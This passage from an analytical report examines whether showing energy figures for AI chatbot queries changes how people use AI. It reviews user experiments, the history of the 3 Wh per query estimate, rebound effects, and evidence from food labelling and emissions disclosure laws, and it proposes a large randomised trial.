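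The drawings raised the share of low-impact choices from 17.8% to 23.8%. People who saw them chose low-quality answers about twice as often (15.1% compared with 7.8%) but were no more willing to wait. Since the other group also knew the impact of each option, the experiment measured the effect of adding drawings, not of disclosure. The result is also less certain than it looks, because the analysis appears to treat all 837 choices as independent although each person made nine of them.

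Starke and colleagues describe the effect as modest. They also concluded that people liked to compromise, because 69% of all choices had a moderate impact. But five of the nine options had a moderate impact and only one had a high impact, so people choosing at random would have picked a moderate one 56% of the time.

In *When LLMs Slow Down* (Kim, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 89 computer science students in a compulsory ethics course at an American university tried a working chatbot with a default mode and five "eco modes". The interface showed the emissions and response time of each answer, along with comparisons such as kilometres driven or hours of running a light bulb. The eco modes imitated a service that handles more requests at once, mostly on fewer chips, and so takes longer to answer. Students experienced real delays, with the time per token rising from about twice the default in the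 first eco mode to ten times the default in the fifth.

About 45% of the students preferred the first eco mode to the default, but fewer than 5% preferred the fifth. Students with stronger environmental values were more likely to accept the first mode, but they also rejected the slowest ones. Almost two-thirds said they were unlikely to use such a system regularly.

Kim and colleagues had no group that tried the slower modes without the emissions figures, so their results show how quickly waiting puts people off but not how many people chose a slower mode because of the figures. Students who noticed the carbon savings were much more likely to prefer an eco mode, though those who already cared about emissions may have paid more attention to the savings. Some of the dislike of the slower modes came from the interface, which had no button to stop a slow answer.

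The savings shown to students were far larger than an ordinary chatbot could achieve. Kim and colleagues calculated that the first eco mode saved about 12 g of CO2 per query, roughly 150 times the emissions from the electricity for Google's median prompt, even without any credit for Google's clean energy. They assumed that the default mode used four chips to answer one request at a time, whereas commercial services batch many requests. Students turned down most of the slower modes even though the savings they saw were unrealistically large.

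The two studies' findings on waiting seem to conflict, possibly because the waits were different. Starke's participants chose slow answers almost three times as often as low-quality ones, but a "slow" recipe took 20 seconds instead of 10, and nobody had to wait for it. In Kim's study, long answers could take more than four minutes.

### Changing a vote

*The Generative Energy Arena (GEA)* (Arriaga, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The two models always come from the same family, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. If a visitor votes for the larger model, the site reveals that the other answer used less energy, without giving a figure in watt-hours, and asks whether they would change their choice "assuming a loss in quality".

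Visitors changed their vote about 46% of the time, with averages from 41% to 52% for different model families. The data cover 694 questions in Spanish, at least 83% of which came from students in an online AI course who had to use the site for an assignment.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The site questioned only people who had voted for the larger model, so votes could only move to the smaller one. Some people might also change their vote whenever a website asks if they are sure, and the site did not ask any group the same question without the energy information. Both models had already answered by the time visitors decided, so switching saved no electricity and visitors gave up nothing by doing it.

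Arriaga and colleagues also report that the smaller models won more than 75% of the time once people knew about the energy. They calculated the new share like this:

**small model's new share = its original votes + all ties + 46% of the large model's votes**

If each model first gets 40% of the votes and the remaining 20% are ties, the small model's new share is 40 + 20 + 18.4 = 78.4%. More than half of its gain comes from the ties, although nobody asked the voters who chose a tie whether energy would change their minds.

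In the first round of voting, before anyone knew about the energy, the smaller models did about as well as the larger ones overall, with a difference of less than 2%. For everyday questions like those in the assignment, such as inventing a slogan or suggesting a recipe, people may often be able to switch to a smaller model without noticing a loss in quality.

The French government's compar:IA service shows energy estimates only after users vote, so the votes cannot measure how people respond to the estimates. Researchers could test this by hiding the estimates from a random half of visitors and comparing which models the two groups choose on later visits.

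### Figures in everyday use

Two small studies followed people as they used a chatbot for their own purposes. In the five-day study by Patkar and colleagues, eleven people sent 278 prompts through a chatbot with three energy modes and used the most efficient mode for 55.8% of them. Patkar and colleagues estimate that the prompts used 165 Wh and would have used 309 Wh if all had run in high-performance mode. That is a 47% reduction, or about 2.6 Wh per person per day, enough to run a ten-watt bulb for 16 minutes.

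The researchers calculated these numbers from token counts, not metered electricity, and assumed that the efficient mode used only 2% as much energy per token as the high-performance one. The result does not depend heavily on this assumption, since the reduction would still have been about 39% if both lower modes had used a quarter as much energy as the high-performance mode. The lack of a real comparison group is a much more serious weakness.

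Participants also reserved the high-performance mode for their most demanding work. They used it for a quarter of their prompts, but those prompts would have accounted for about 47% of the energy if every prompt had run in that mode. Three heavy users consumed 77% of the group's energy. Participants did not shorten their prompts.

The participants knew what the study was about, received a reminder every morning and answered questions about their energy awareness every evening. Patkar and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may have chosen the efficient mode because they thought they were supposed to. At least one participant was also unimpressed by the figures alone and wanted "something that speaks a bit more to the heart".

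Before building the chatbot, the researchers surveyed 77 people. About 69% wanted an energy-efficient mode, but only 39% said they would choose an efficient model if it performed worse.

*GPTFOOTPRINT* (Graves, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested a browser extension that adds a panel to ChatGPT. The panel shows the user's total energy and water use as hours of running a light bulb and cups of water. It also shows a score out of 100 that falls with every query, and faster when queries come close together. After every seven queries, a message suggests taking a break.

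Nine students used the extension for a week. They said they had learned a lot from it, and several felt guilty about their use of ChatGPT. But together they sent 134 queries, 19% more than the 113 they had sent the week before. Four students sent fewer queries, four sent more and one sent the same number.

The increase does not show that the panel encouraged people to use ChatGPT. One student went from 1 query to 16 because they had writing they needed to do, and without that student the total rose only from 112 to 118. Two others had sent no queries the week before and may have used ChatGPT because they were in a study about it. With only nine people and no comparison group, the panel could have usefully reduced queries, increased them or had no effect.

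The result is still notable because use did not fall even though the panel greatly overstated the energy. It added 2.9 Wh for every query, nearly ten times the 0.3 Wh estimated in Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* The amount was the same for every query, so asking for a shorter answer did not lower it. The total, which the panel illustrated with light bulbs and cups of water, depended only on the number of queries.

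The break messages may have helped a little. They appeared ten times. The student paused for at least 24 minutes after three of them, and sent another query within ten minutes of the other seven.

Giudici, Vitali and Brambilla, in *Empowering Users toward Environmentally Sustainable Digital Practices*, tested another browser extension on ten university staff. The staff's confidence that they could act sustainably rose from 4.2 to 4.8 out of 7, a change of borderline statistical significance. Their belief that such actions make a difference fell, though not significantly. The study did not measure whether anyone changed how they used AI.

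### Matching the model to the task

A display might work better if it told people which model a task needs. *The Electricity Cost of Everyday AI*, a draft by Zhang and Long (2026), describes an experiment in which participants say how they would handle common tasks, such as checking the weather or debugging code. They then see a recommended level of AI for each task and a rough comparison of energy and cost. The draft says that this moved people away from unnecessarily powerful models, but it doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effect, and its conclusion refers to "expected empirical results". The project's website, AI Sustainability Research's *AI Over-Compute*, describes its contents as a research design and not final estimates. The experiment is therefore not yet evidence that recommendations work.

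In a separate analysis of 10,000 public chatbot conversations, also in the draft, Zhang and Long estimate that 6.4% needed no language model and another 35.4% needed only a small one. Giving each conversation the least powerful tool it needed would have saved about 76% of the energy if they had all run on a reasoning model, but only about 10% if they had all run on an ordinary large model, probably because simple tasks use little energy in the first place. The labels for what each conversation needed are preliminary and people still need to check them, but they suggest that advice about which model to use would save much more energy in an app that uses reasoning by default.

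### How far to trust the results

| Study | Participants | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klesel and Messer | 365 UK adults, one task | Random group without energy grades | Choice of efficient model rose from 4.7% to 39.3% |
| Starke and colleagues | 93 people, nine imagined choices each | Random group without drawings | Low-impact choices rose from 17.8% to 23.8% |
| Arriaga and colleagues | 694 questions, mostly from students | The same person's first vote | 46% of votes for the larger model changed |
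| Kim and colleagues | 89 students, one session | No group without figures | Preference for eco mode fell from 45% to under 5% as delays grew |
| Patkar and colleagues | 11 people, five days | Imagined week in high-performance mode | Modelled energy 47% lower |
| Graves and colleagues | 9 students, one week | The same people's previous week | Queries rose by 19% |
| Giudici and colleagues | 10 university staff, one session | The same people's earlier answers | Confidence rose; change in use not measured |

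The studies that randomly assigned people to groups used set tasks or imagined choices, and the studies of everyday use had no control group. None measured electricity or lasted longer than a week. None compared showing the watt-hours under each answer, the simplest form of per-query disclosure, with showing no number.

In most of the studies, cues such as a dead plant or a button marked "eco" made it easy for participants to guess which choice the researchers hoped for. The set tasks also had little at stake. When students in Graves's study had job applications and essays to write, they used ChatGPT more, and several said that its usefulness outweighed their wish to cut back.

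Effects from small studies also tend to shrink when governments or companies try similar ideas on large numbers of people. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) examined *nudges*, which change how a choice is presented but leave all the options open. It covered 126 randomised trials with 23 million participants, including every trial run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test such ideas for governments. In the nudge units' trials, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in nudge trials published in academic journals.

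DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of this gap to selective publication, which small samples make worse, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. In a small study, only a large estimate is statistically significant, so journals that prefer significant results publish the studies in which chance made the effect look bigger and reject similar studies in which it did not. Their 2020 working paper also reports that most forecasters overestimated the nudge units' effects, although people who worked on nudges were almost exactly right.

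Dividing Klesel and Messer's increase of 35 percentage points by six would not give a reliable forecast. The main worry is that people in a real app would pay less attention and already have a model selected. Nutrition labels, similarly, worked far less well in French supermarkets than in laboratories. Selective publication is a smaller worry, because the effect is much too large to be a lucky result from a small sample. It is a bigger concern for the experiment with drawings of plants, which had a small sample and a result that was only just significant.

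Together, the experiments are good evidence that a clear grade can change which model people pick when they have to choose one and can see the grade. They provide almost no evidence on whether showing a watt-hour figure under each answer would reduce energy use over several months.

### A trial that could answer the question

A large provider could find out by testing the figure in its own app. It would assign accounts to groups at random instead of asking for volunteers, and introduce the figure as an ordinary feature, so that people would not feel they were in a study about saving energy. Zhang and Long propose four groups: one with no energy information, one with a label, one with a recommended model and one with a smaller model already selected. A useful version for per-query disclosure would have five:

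- the usual app, with no energy information
- watt-hours under each answer
- an estimate for a large and a small model before the user sends the query
- the same estimate with a recommended model
- a smaller model selected by default, which users can easily change

Everyone in the proposed experiment would have the same models to choose from. Patkar's participants received the energy figures and the efficient mode together, so nobody can tell which one changed their behaviour. In the proposed experiment, the difference between the first two groups would show what a law requiring only an energy figure could achieve. The last group's results would show how much energy a provider could save without relying on users to read anything.

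The main outcome should be the total energy each account uses, including repeated attempts. Counting how often people pick the small model would miss those who try it, dislike the answer and ask the large one. Zhang and Long suggest measuring the energy for each successful task:

**energy per successful task = (energy for first attempts + energy for repeats) ÷ number of successful tasks**

Suppose a large model uses 0.3 Wh per task and always succeeds, while a small one uses 0.08 Wh. A hundred tasks take 30 Wh on the large model and 8 Wh on the small one. If 30 tasks fail on the small model and people repeat them on the large one, that adds 9 Wh. The total is then 17 Wh, and the saving falls from 73% to 43%. If more than 73 tasks failed, starting with the small model would use more energy than using only the large one.

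The provider should calculate energy using a fixed rate per token for each model, and use the same rates in every group. Otherwise, a change in how busy its servers were could look like a change in users' behaviour.

The trial would have to be very large. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the approximate number of accounts is:

**accounts per group = 15.7 × (spread ÷ effect)²**

The spread is the standard deviation of energy use between accounts, divided by the average. A spread of 3 is an invented value, but plausible for such uneven use. At that spread, a trial would need about 353,000 accounts per group to detect a 2% reduction. With 180 people per group, about as many as Klesel and Messer had, it could reliably detect only reductions of almost 90% or more.

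Comparing each account with its own past use would make the trial more precise. If energy use before the trial correlated at 0.8 with use during it, about 127,000 accounts per group would be enough. Even without this adjustment, five groups would need fewer than 1.8 million accounts in total. Starke and colleagues report that ChatGPT had almost 800 million weekly users in 2025.

The trial should last about a year, to see whether people stop noticing the figure. After three months, the provider could remove it from a random half of the accounts that had it. If those people kept using less energy, they had learned something from the figure or changed their habits. If they went back to their old use, the figure had worked only as a reminder.

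Some people might respond to the energy figure by taking their most demanding work to another company's chatbot, which would look like a saving in the provider's records. A survey of a few thousand users in each group could check for this. For business accounts, the provider should assign everyone in an organisation to the same group, because colleagues share settings and advice.

Independent researchers should publish their analysis plan before the trial starts and have the right to publish the result whatever it is. A provider would have a reason to hide a large effect if it wanted to avoid a disclosure law, or a small one if it wanted credit for its green features. A government could also require large providers to show the figure to a random share of accounts for a year before it decides whether they must show it to everyone.

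## When the disclosed figure is lower than people expect

An energy figure could also make people use AI more. Someone who avoids chatbots because they think each answer takes a lot of electricity may stop worrying after seeing "0.3 Wh", while someone who thought an answer took almost none may cut back. Whether use rises or falls depends on what people believed beforehand, which surveys measure only roughly.

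### What people think a query uses

Large surveys tend to measure concern or awareness, not people's estimates of energy use. In AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025), 41% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact, compared with 29% for meat production and 23% for air travel. This might mean people overestimate AI's energy use, but they could also be worried about its growth or pollution near data centres.

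Many people seem not to have thought about AI's environmental impacts. The Engineer's *UK public oblivious to AI energy use* reported that only 16% of the British public knew that chatbots had environmental impacts. The IET (2024), the engineering institution that commissioned the survey, says it covered 2,000 people in November 2024. ADM+S Centre's *Australians aware of AI’s environmental costs* (2026) found that many Australians knew about the impacts but few had considered their own contribution.

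Patkar and colleagues did ask for estimates in their survey of 77 people, mostly academics, developers and students. One question was how many ChatGPT prompts use as much energy as a full phone charge. The researchers put the right answer at 30 to 40, which implies that a charge takes about 12 Wh. The guesses then convert as follows:

| Prompts per phone charge | Share of people | Implied energy per prompt |
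|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22% | 0.6 Wh |
| 50 | 25% | 0.24 Wh |
| 100 | 26% | 0.12 Wh |
| 1,000 | 21% | 0.012 Wh |
| 10,000 | 6% | 0.0012 Wh |

Nearly half of the answers were 20 or 50 prompts, which is within the range of current estimates for a short query. About a quarter were too low by a factor of 20 or more, and none were far too high.

The same people gave a different impression when they compared a ChatGPT query with a Google search. Almost half said the query used five times as much energy, and a third said ten times. The paper's headline finding is that 68 people (88.3%) misestimated the ratio. Exactly 68 people answered two, five or ten times, so the finding seems to count the 25 who chose ten as wrong, even though ten is close to the paper's own answer. Nobody outside Google knows the true ratio. The paper assumes 0.04 Wh for a search, but Google's figure from 2009 was 0.3 Wh, which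 would make a search and a ChatGPT query about equal.

Almost half of the participants (45.5%) said access to energy data would influence how they use AI, but that doesn't show whether they would use it more or less.

### The rise and fall of the 3 Wh estimate

Many people who have a number in mind probably got it from the claim that a ChatGPT query uses 3 Wh, ten times as much as a Google search. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) traces the claim to a 2023 remark by John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times more than a keyword search. Later that year, Alex de Vries multiplied Google's figure of 0.3 Wh per search by ten. But Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI, and Google's figure was 14 years old.

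Epoch AI traces the estimate to a different source, a calculation by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm assumed 4,000 tokens in the question and 2,000 in the answer, far more than in a typical chat.

The 3 Wh figure spread widely. Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy consumption, published up to April 2025, and found that 53 gave that figure or the comparison with a search, while only five called for caution. In May 2025, three months after Epoch AI had published a much lower estimate, Cambridge's Bennett School (2025) still used 2.9 Wh, although it did so to show how little energy that is.

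Epoch AI's estimate assumed an answer of 500 tokens from a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, with two arithmetic operations per parameter:

**500 tokens × 2 × 100 billion = 100 trillion operations**

An Nvidia H100 chip can do 989 trillion operations a second, but Epoch AI assumed it runs at only a tenth of that speed when answering queries. The answer therefore takes about one second of chip time. Each chip, with its share of the server and data centre, can draw 1,500 watts, and Epoch AI assumed an average of 70% of that, or 1,050 watts. Running at that power for one second uses 0.29 Wh.

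Shorter answers account for most of the revision. If energy rises in proportion to tokens and parameters, cutting the answer from 2,000 tokens to 500 and the model from 175 billion parameters to 100 billion lowers the estimate from 3 Wh to about 0.4 Wh.

The old figure may have been reasonable for some chatbots when it appeared. Hannah Ritchie, head of research at the data website Our World in Data, notes in Sustainability by Numbers' *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?* (2025) that Google's reported 33-fold improvement implies its median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024. She also wonders whether Sam Altman relied on Epoch AI's estimate when he gave 0.34 Wh for ChatGPT. If so, his figure does not independently confirm Epoch AI's.

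More recent estimates are still well below 3 Wh. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, puts a text query at 0.1 to 0.6 Wh. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives 0.6 Wh for a message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. OpenAI already uses the lower numbers to reassure people. A page for educators on its training site quotes Epoch AI's estimate and Epoch's conclusion that even heavy chat use is a small fraction of a person's electricity use.

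### The argument that chatbot use hardly matters

Ritchie and the independent writer Andy Masley compare chatbot use with everything else a person does, and argue that people should stop worrying about their own use. Ritchie rounds Google's figure up to 0.3 Wh per query and calculates that ten queries a day come to 0.03% of the average Briton's electricity use. Masley, in *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, estimates that it takes about 1,000 prompts to raise a person's emissions by 1%. In *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, he gives a range of 200 to 1,000 prompts.

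The conclusion does not depend on the exact figure. Ritchie's *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?*, published on Sustainability by Numbers, used an older, higher estimate of 3 g of CO2 per query. Even at that rate, ten queries a day for a year came to 11 kg, or 0.16% of the average Briton's emissions from energy and industry.

Comparisons with a Google search are misleading because ten times a tiny amount is still tiny. Masley gives the example of a digital clock, which uses a million times as much power as an analogue watch, yet people don't worry about buying one.

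A number under every answer could also draw effort away from heating, driving and diet if it made people feel guiltier about using AI. Masley imagines a friend who tries to help the climate by closing his laptop three and a half minutes early every day, and calls this hopeless compared with other changes the friend could make. Such mistakes are plausible, since even people who care about the climate often misjudge which actions cut emissions most (Savoia and Roozenbeek, 2026). Willison (2025) quotes Ritchie's impression that many climate-conscious people already feel guilty about using ChatGPT and judge others for it.

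In *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, however, Masley supports making AI companies' energy use more transparent. He objects to treating ordinary chats as a serious climate problem.

### Total demand and heavier uses

Short chats don't add up to much electricity, even across the world, although a common reply to low figures is that small amounts add up. According to an article in Knowable Magazine, the computer scientist Ivana Drobnjak used OpenAI's numbers from 2025 to estimate that people were sending ChatGPT about 3.2 billion queries a day by May 2026. At 0.34 Wh each, that is about 0.4 TWh a year, or 0.07% of the 565 TWh that all the world's data centres will use in 2026, according to a projection cited by Bahi. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* calculates that replacing every conventional web search with a simple AI query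 would take less than 1% of data centres' electricity.

People increasingly use AI for much more than short chats. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather calls the low chatbot figures "basically right", but his own work with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, used far more energy. Over eight weeks, he typed 1,138 prompts, which triggered more than 14,000 model calls and used an estimated 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh. The same number of ordinary chat prompts would have used about 0.3 kWh.

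Simon Couch, who often runs two or three coding agents at once, draws the same distinction in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026). He thinks the reassuring conclusion is right for people who use a chat website, but not for people who work as he does.

In Bahi's example of a daily routine, twenty short answers, three reasoning answers, one long document, two images and one agent task together use 176 Wh, and the agent task accounts for 85% of it. If a billion people each sent twenty short queries and ran ten agent tasks a day, they would use about as much electricity as all data centres in 2026. The agent figure comes from Hausfather's own records, though, and he says he probably uses AI far more than most people.

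Ritchie and Masley are right about the person who asks a chatbot a few questions a day. Their conclusion partly holds even for Hausfather's agent use, a year of which would add only about 2% to an average American's emissions. But it doesn't follow that AI's total demand is unimportant. Ostrovsky reports that AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide and that data centres' power needs have roughly doubled every year. Ritchie herself says that data centres can strain local grids and that her advice might not apply to people who generate a lot of video.

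A disclosure rule could serve both sides of this dispute if it required a figure for each task instead of one typical figure. Separate figures would reassure people about short chats and warn them about the tasks that use the most energy or compute.

### When accurate information raises use

The best-known case of information backfiring is a study of household electricity use. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, told Californian households how their use compared with the neighbourhood average. Households above the average cut their use, but those below it increased theirs, which psychologists call a *boomerang effect*. Some of the below-average households also received a hand-drawn smiling face as a sign of approval, and they kept their use low.

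That experiment told people about their neighbours' energy use, not how much energy an activity takes, so it is stronger evidence that monthly summaries comparing users could increase use than that a bare "0.3 Wh" could. The increase also seems avoidable. Opower's letters compare neighbours and include signs of approval, and in trials of the letters even the tenth of households that used the least electricity cut their use slightly.

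*Public perceptions of energy consumption and savings* (Attari, DeKay and colleagues, 2010) found that people slightly overestimated the energy used by low-energy devices and greatly underestimated that used by high-energy ones. If people judge AI in the same way, the disclosed figure will be slightly lower than they expect for a short chat and much higher for an agent task. The study measured beliefs and did not test what people do after they are corrected.

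Starbucks customers may have overestimated the calories in drinks, yet drink calories did not rise after New York required calorie counts. This is some evidence that people do not necessarily consume more of something when it turns out to be better than they feared. People can also come to care more about their impact without changing their behaviour. In the trial by Graves and colleagues, the nine students' average concern about the impact of their queries rose from 3.0 to 3.6 out of 5, but they did not send fewer queries.

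### An example with two groups of users

Suppose a query really uses 0.3 Wh. Half of users think it uses ten times as much, 3 Wh, and the other half think it uses a tenth, 0.03 Wh. Then everyone sees the true figure. The first group now has less reason to hold back and the second has more. The overall change is:

**change in energy = first group's share of energy × its increase − second group's share × its decrease**

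The result depends on how people respond and on how much energy each group used before:

| Assumption | First group | Second group | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use changes by 5% for each watt-hour of error; equal shares of energy | +13.5% | −1.35% | +6% |
| Use changes by 10% for a tenfold error; equal shares | +10% | −10% | No change |
| Use changes by 10% for a tenfold error; second group uses three-quarters of the energy | +10% | −10% | −5% |

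In the first case, people respond to the size of their error in watt-hours. The first group was wrong by 2.7 Wh and the second by 0.27 Wh, so the increase is ten times the decrease. In the other two cases, people respond to the ratio of their estimate to the actual figure, and both groups were wrong by a factor of ten. The third case is plausible because people who think queries use almost no energy have less reason to limit them.

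The average guess is the same in all three cases, about 1.5 Wh, which is five times the actual figure. Researchers who knew only from a survey that people overestimate on average could therefore not predict whether disclosure would raise or lower energy use. They would also need to know how much each person uses AI and how strongly each responds to the disclosed figure.

The total also depends on which tasks change. Someone who feels reassured and sends ten more short queries a day would use about 100 Wh more a month. Giving up a single agent task like Hausfather's would save 150 Wh.

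### Moral licensing and rebound

A low figure could also raise energy use through moral licensing, both in the chatbot and elsewhere. For example, a user who has picked the efficient model might feel entitled to leave the heating on.

The most relevant evidence for licensing is *For Better or for Worse?* (Tiefenbeck, Staake and colleagues, 2013). Residents who received weekly feedback on their water consumption used less water than a control group but more electricity. The study measured real behaviour over several weeks, but in only one block of flats.

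Laboratory evidence is less reliable. *Do Green Products Make Us Better People?* (Mazar and Zhong, 2010) found that people who had bought green products were more likely to cheat afterwards. *Green consumption does not make people cheat* (Urban, Bahník and Kohlová, 2019) reports three failed attempts to replicate this. Licensing could still occur with AI, because Klesel and Messer's test was far too small to detect it.

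*Rebound* is an increase in use that cancels part of an energy saving, usually because efficiency makes something cheaper or easier. It can happen without any feeling of entitlement. Patkar and colleagues warn that people who choose an efficient model might send extra prompts or repeat the task on a larger model. If the small model uses a quarter as much energy per prompt as the larger one, its users would have to send four times as many prompts to cancel the whole saving.

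A much larger rebound may help explain the growth in AI's energy use. Hausfather notes that AI chips now do about 150 times as much arithmetic per joule as in 2016, yet AI's total energy use has grown. He attributes this to the *Jevons paradox*, in which greater efficiency increases use so much that total consumption rises. But AI also became far more capable over the same period, and people would probably have used it more even without the efficiency gains, so the growth doesn't show how much of the extra use efficiency caused.

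Studies of other products usually find a smaller rebound. *The rebound effect is overplayed* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2013) concludes that people drive efficient cars somewhat more but still save energy overall. AI users have less reason to rebound than drivers of efficient cars, because disclosure does not lower the price of a query. Someone with a free account or a flat monthly subscription saves no money by choosing a smaller model, so they have nothing extra to spend on more queries.

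## How providers respond when they must publish a figure

Some supporters of disclosure argue that it works even when customers ignore it, because companies change their products to avoid publishing a bad number. Evidence from food labels and company emissions reports partly supports this. Companies did respond, but often only slightly, and in one of the best-studied cases shoppers also took notice of the disclosure.

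### Recipes and menus

The largest effect in food research concerns trans fat, an artificial fat linked to heart disease. Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors*, estimate that labelling cut the trans fat in products by 64.3% (95% interval: 37.5% to 91.1%) and the sodium by 8.9% (0.6% to 17.3%). These estimates rest on only three studies of trans fat and four of sodium. Manufacturers also faced pressure from sources other than labels, since Denmark had limited trans fat by law in 2003.

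The same analysis found no significant change in the calories, sugar or saturated fat in products, though few studies had measured these. In Tufts University's *Front and center* (2018), senior author Dariush Mozaffarian suggests that companies can change additives more easily than ingredients that occur naturally in food. A biscuit maker can replace one fat with another and keep roughly the same biscuit, but cutting a quarter of its calories is much harder.

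After posting calorie counts, restaurants seem to have changed their new menu items more than their existing recipes. *Changes in Calorie Content of Menu Items at Large Chain Restaurants* (Grummon, Petimar and colleagues, 2021) followed 59 American chains from 2012 to 2019. Items introduced after the chains posted calorie counts had 113 fewer calories than items introduced before, a fall of about 25%. The calorie content of items that stayed on the menu throughout did not change, and neither did the average for whole menus.

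The 25% figure is less reliable than it looks. Before adjustment for time trends, the average new item fell by 81 calories, from 457 to 376, so the rest of the 113-calorie adjusted fall depends on assuming that new items would otherwise have become more calorific. New food dishes barely changed, from 592 calories to 584. New drinks and toppings fell by more, but not by enough to explain the 81 calories, so the chains must also have launched more drinks and toppings relative to food. When Grummon and colleagues excluded items sold for less than a year, the adjusted fall shrank to 62 calories and was no longer statistically significant.

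English menus changed in a similar way after calorie counts became compulsory in 2022. In *Changes in energy content of menu items at out-of-home food outlets*, Essman, Burgoine and colleagues (2025) compared the online menus of 78 chains in September 2021 and September 2022. The average item had 9 fewer calories, a fall of 2%. Burgers averaged 103 fewer calories and drinks 36 fewer. The fall came from chains dropping some items and adding lighter ones. The calorie content of dishes on both menus did not change significantly, although earlier research had suggested that chains might quietly trim their recipes ("health by stealth").

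This gives some support to the claim that disclosure can work even when few customers use it, because only about 6% of English diners used the calorie counts. But Essman and colleagues had no comparison group. They also had no sales figures, so a salad that nobody orders counts as much as the most popular burger. If diners keep ordering the higher-calorie dishes, a lower menu average does little to reduce the calories they eat.

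### Designing to a threshold

Chile's warning labels produced a clearer change in recipes. Since June 2016, manufacturers have had to put a warning on the front of packaged food that exceeds set limits, initially 350 calories and 22.5 grams of sugar per 100 grams. Barahona, Otero and Otero examined breakfast cereals in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (2023). Of 55 cereals above the calorie limit in 2016, 13 were below it two years later, eight of them right at the limit. Of 27 above the sugar limit, nine moved below it, six of them to within 2.5 grams of it. Weighted by sales before the law, the sugar in cereals fell by 11.5% and the calories by 2.8%.

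Sales of labelled cereals fell by 26% relative to unlabelled ones, and by about 40% for cereals that people had wrongly believed to be low in calories, so manufacturers had a strong commercial reason to avoid the warning. Barahona and colleagues estimate that consumers benefited 70% more with reformulation than they would have if companies had changed neither recipes nor prices. The case shows that producers can add to the effect of a label that customers use, but it doesn't show that customers are unimportant.

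The response also depends on how much a change costs. Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2024) found in *Single-Threshold Food Labeling Policies* that clustering just below the limits varied widely between types of food. They link this variation to differences in the cost of changing the recipe.

A company benefits from a threshold only by crossing it. Under the EU energy label, fridge makers behaved like the cereal makers and designed models that only just reached a better class. On the old scale, a fridge with a reference use of 500 kWh a year had to use less than 165 kWh for an A++ and less than 110 kWh for an A+++. Cutting a model's use from 170 kWh to just under 165 kWh gained a class, while the much larger cut from 160 to 130 kWh gained nothing on the label.

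An AI label would create the same incentives. If the best class ended at 0.25 Wh for a standard answer, a provider at 0.28 Wh would probably lower its figure to qualify, while one at 3 Wh would have no reason to try. Having several classes would put a limit within reach of more providers. Where the limits are set also matters. In Barahona and colleagues' model of the cereal market, the sugar limit that improves diets the most is stricter than the one that gives shoppers the most information. This stricter limit, chosen to encourage reformulation, would cut sugar intake by a further 38%.

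A plain number gives companies no limit to aim for. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, a review, found two studies of labels that gave only numbers, and neither detected companies reformulating their products. All but one of the studies of labels that interpreted the numbers, for instance with traffic-light colours, detected some reformulation. This suggests that a watt-hour figure alone under each answer may not change what providers do, but two studies are limited evidence, and publishing plain numbers has had some effect on company emissions.

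### Companies that had to publish their emissions

Since late 2013, UK-incorporated companies listed on major stock exchanges have had to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, though the law does not require them to cut them. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with about 100 listed companies elsewhere in the EU. The British companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their profit margins.

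Most of this information was already public. The EU's carbon market published emissions for each factory, and more than two-thirds of the British companies also reported voluntarily to an international disclosure project. Under the new law, each company's emissions appeared as one total where investors would see it. An AI disclosure rule might likewise have some effect even if outsiders had already estimated the figures.

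The size of the effect is uncertain, and in the main analysis the gap between the two groups closed after about two years. The estimated fall ranges from about 5% to 26%, depending on which years the researchers include and whether they count factory shutdowns as a result of the law. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2020) put the fall at 14 to 18% in an earlier draft, and Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated about 16% from different data.

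Other regulation could explain some of the fall in emissions. Britain raised the carbon price for electricity producers in 2013, so Downar and colleagues left power plants out, though including them made almost no difference. The disclosure law also introduced other environmental reporting duties, and the researchers cannot separate the effect of those duties from that of emissions disclosure.

Emissions fell by about 10% relative to sales and 13% relative to production costs, which suggests that lower output was not the main cause. Neither ratio rules out outsourcing. If a company starts buying a part it used to make, the emissions from making it move to the supplier, but the price of the part still counts in the company's costs. The company's emissions per pound of cost therefore fall.

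A US reporting programme helps separate the effect of publishing emissions from the effect of measuring them. From 2010, large industrial sites had to measure their emissions and report them to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which first published the data in January 2012. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared these sites with Canadian ones, which had been disclosing since 2004. Emissions at the US sites fell by 7.9% after publication, but did not fall significantly while the sites were reporting only to the EPA. The second finding is less certain because Tomar had to estimate the sites' emissions before the programme began.

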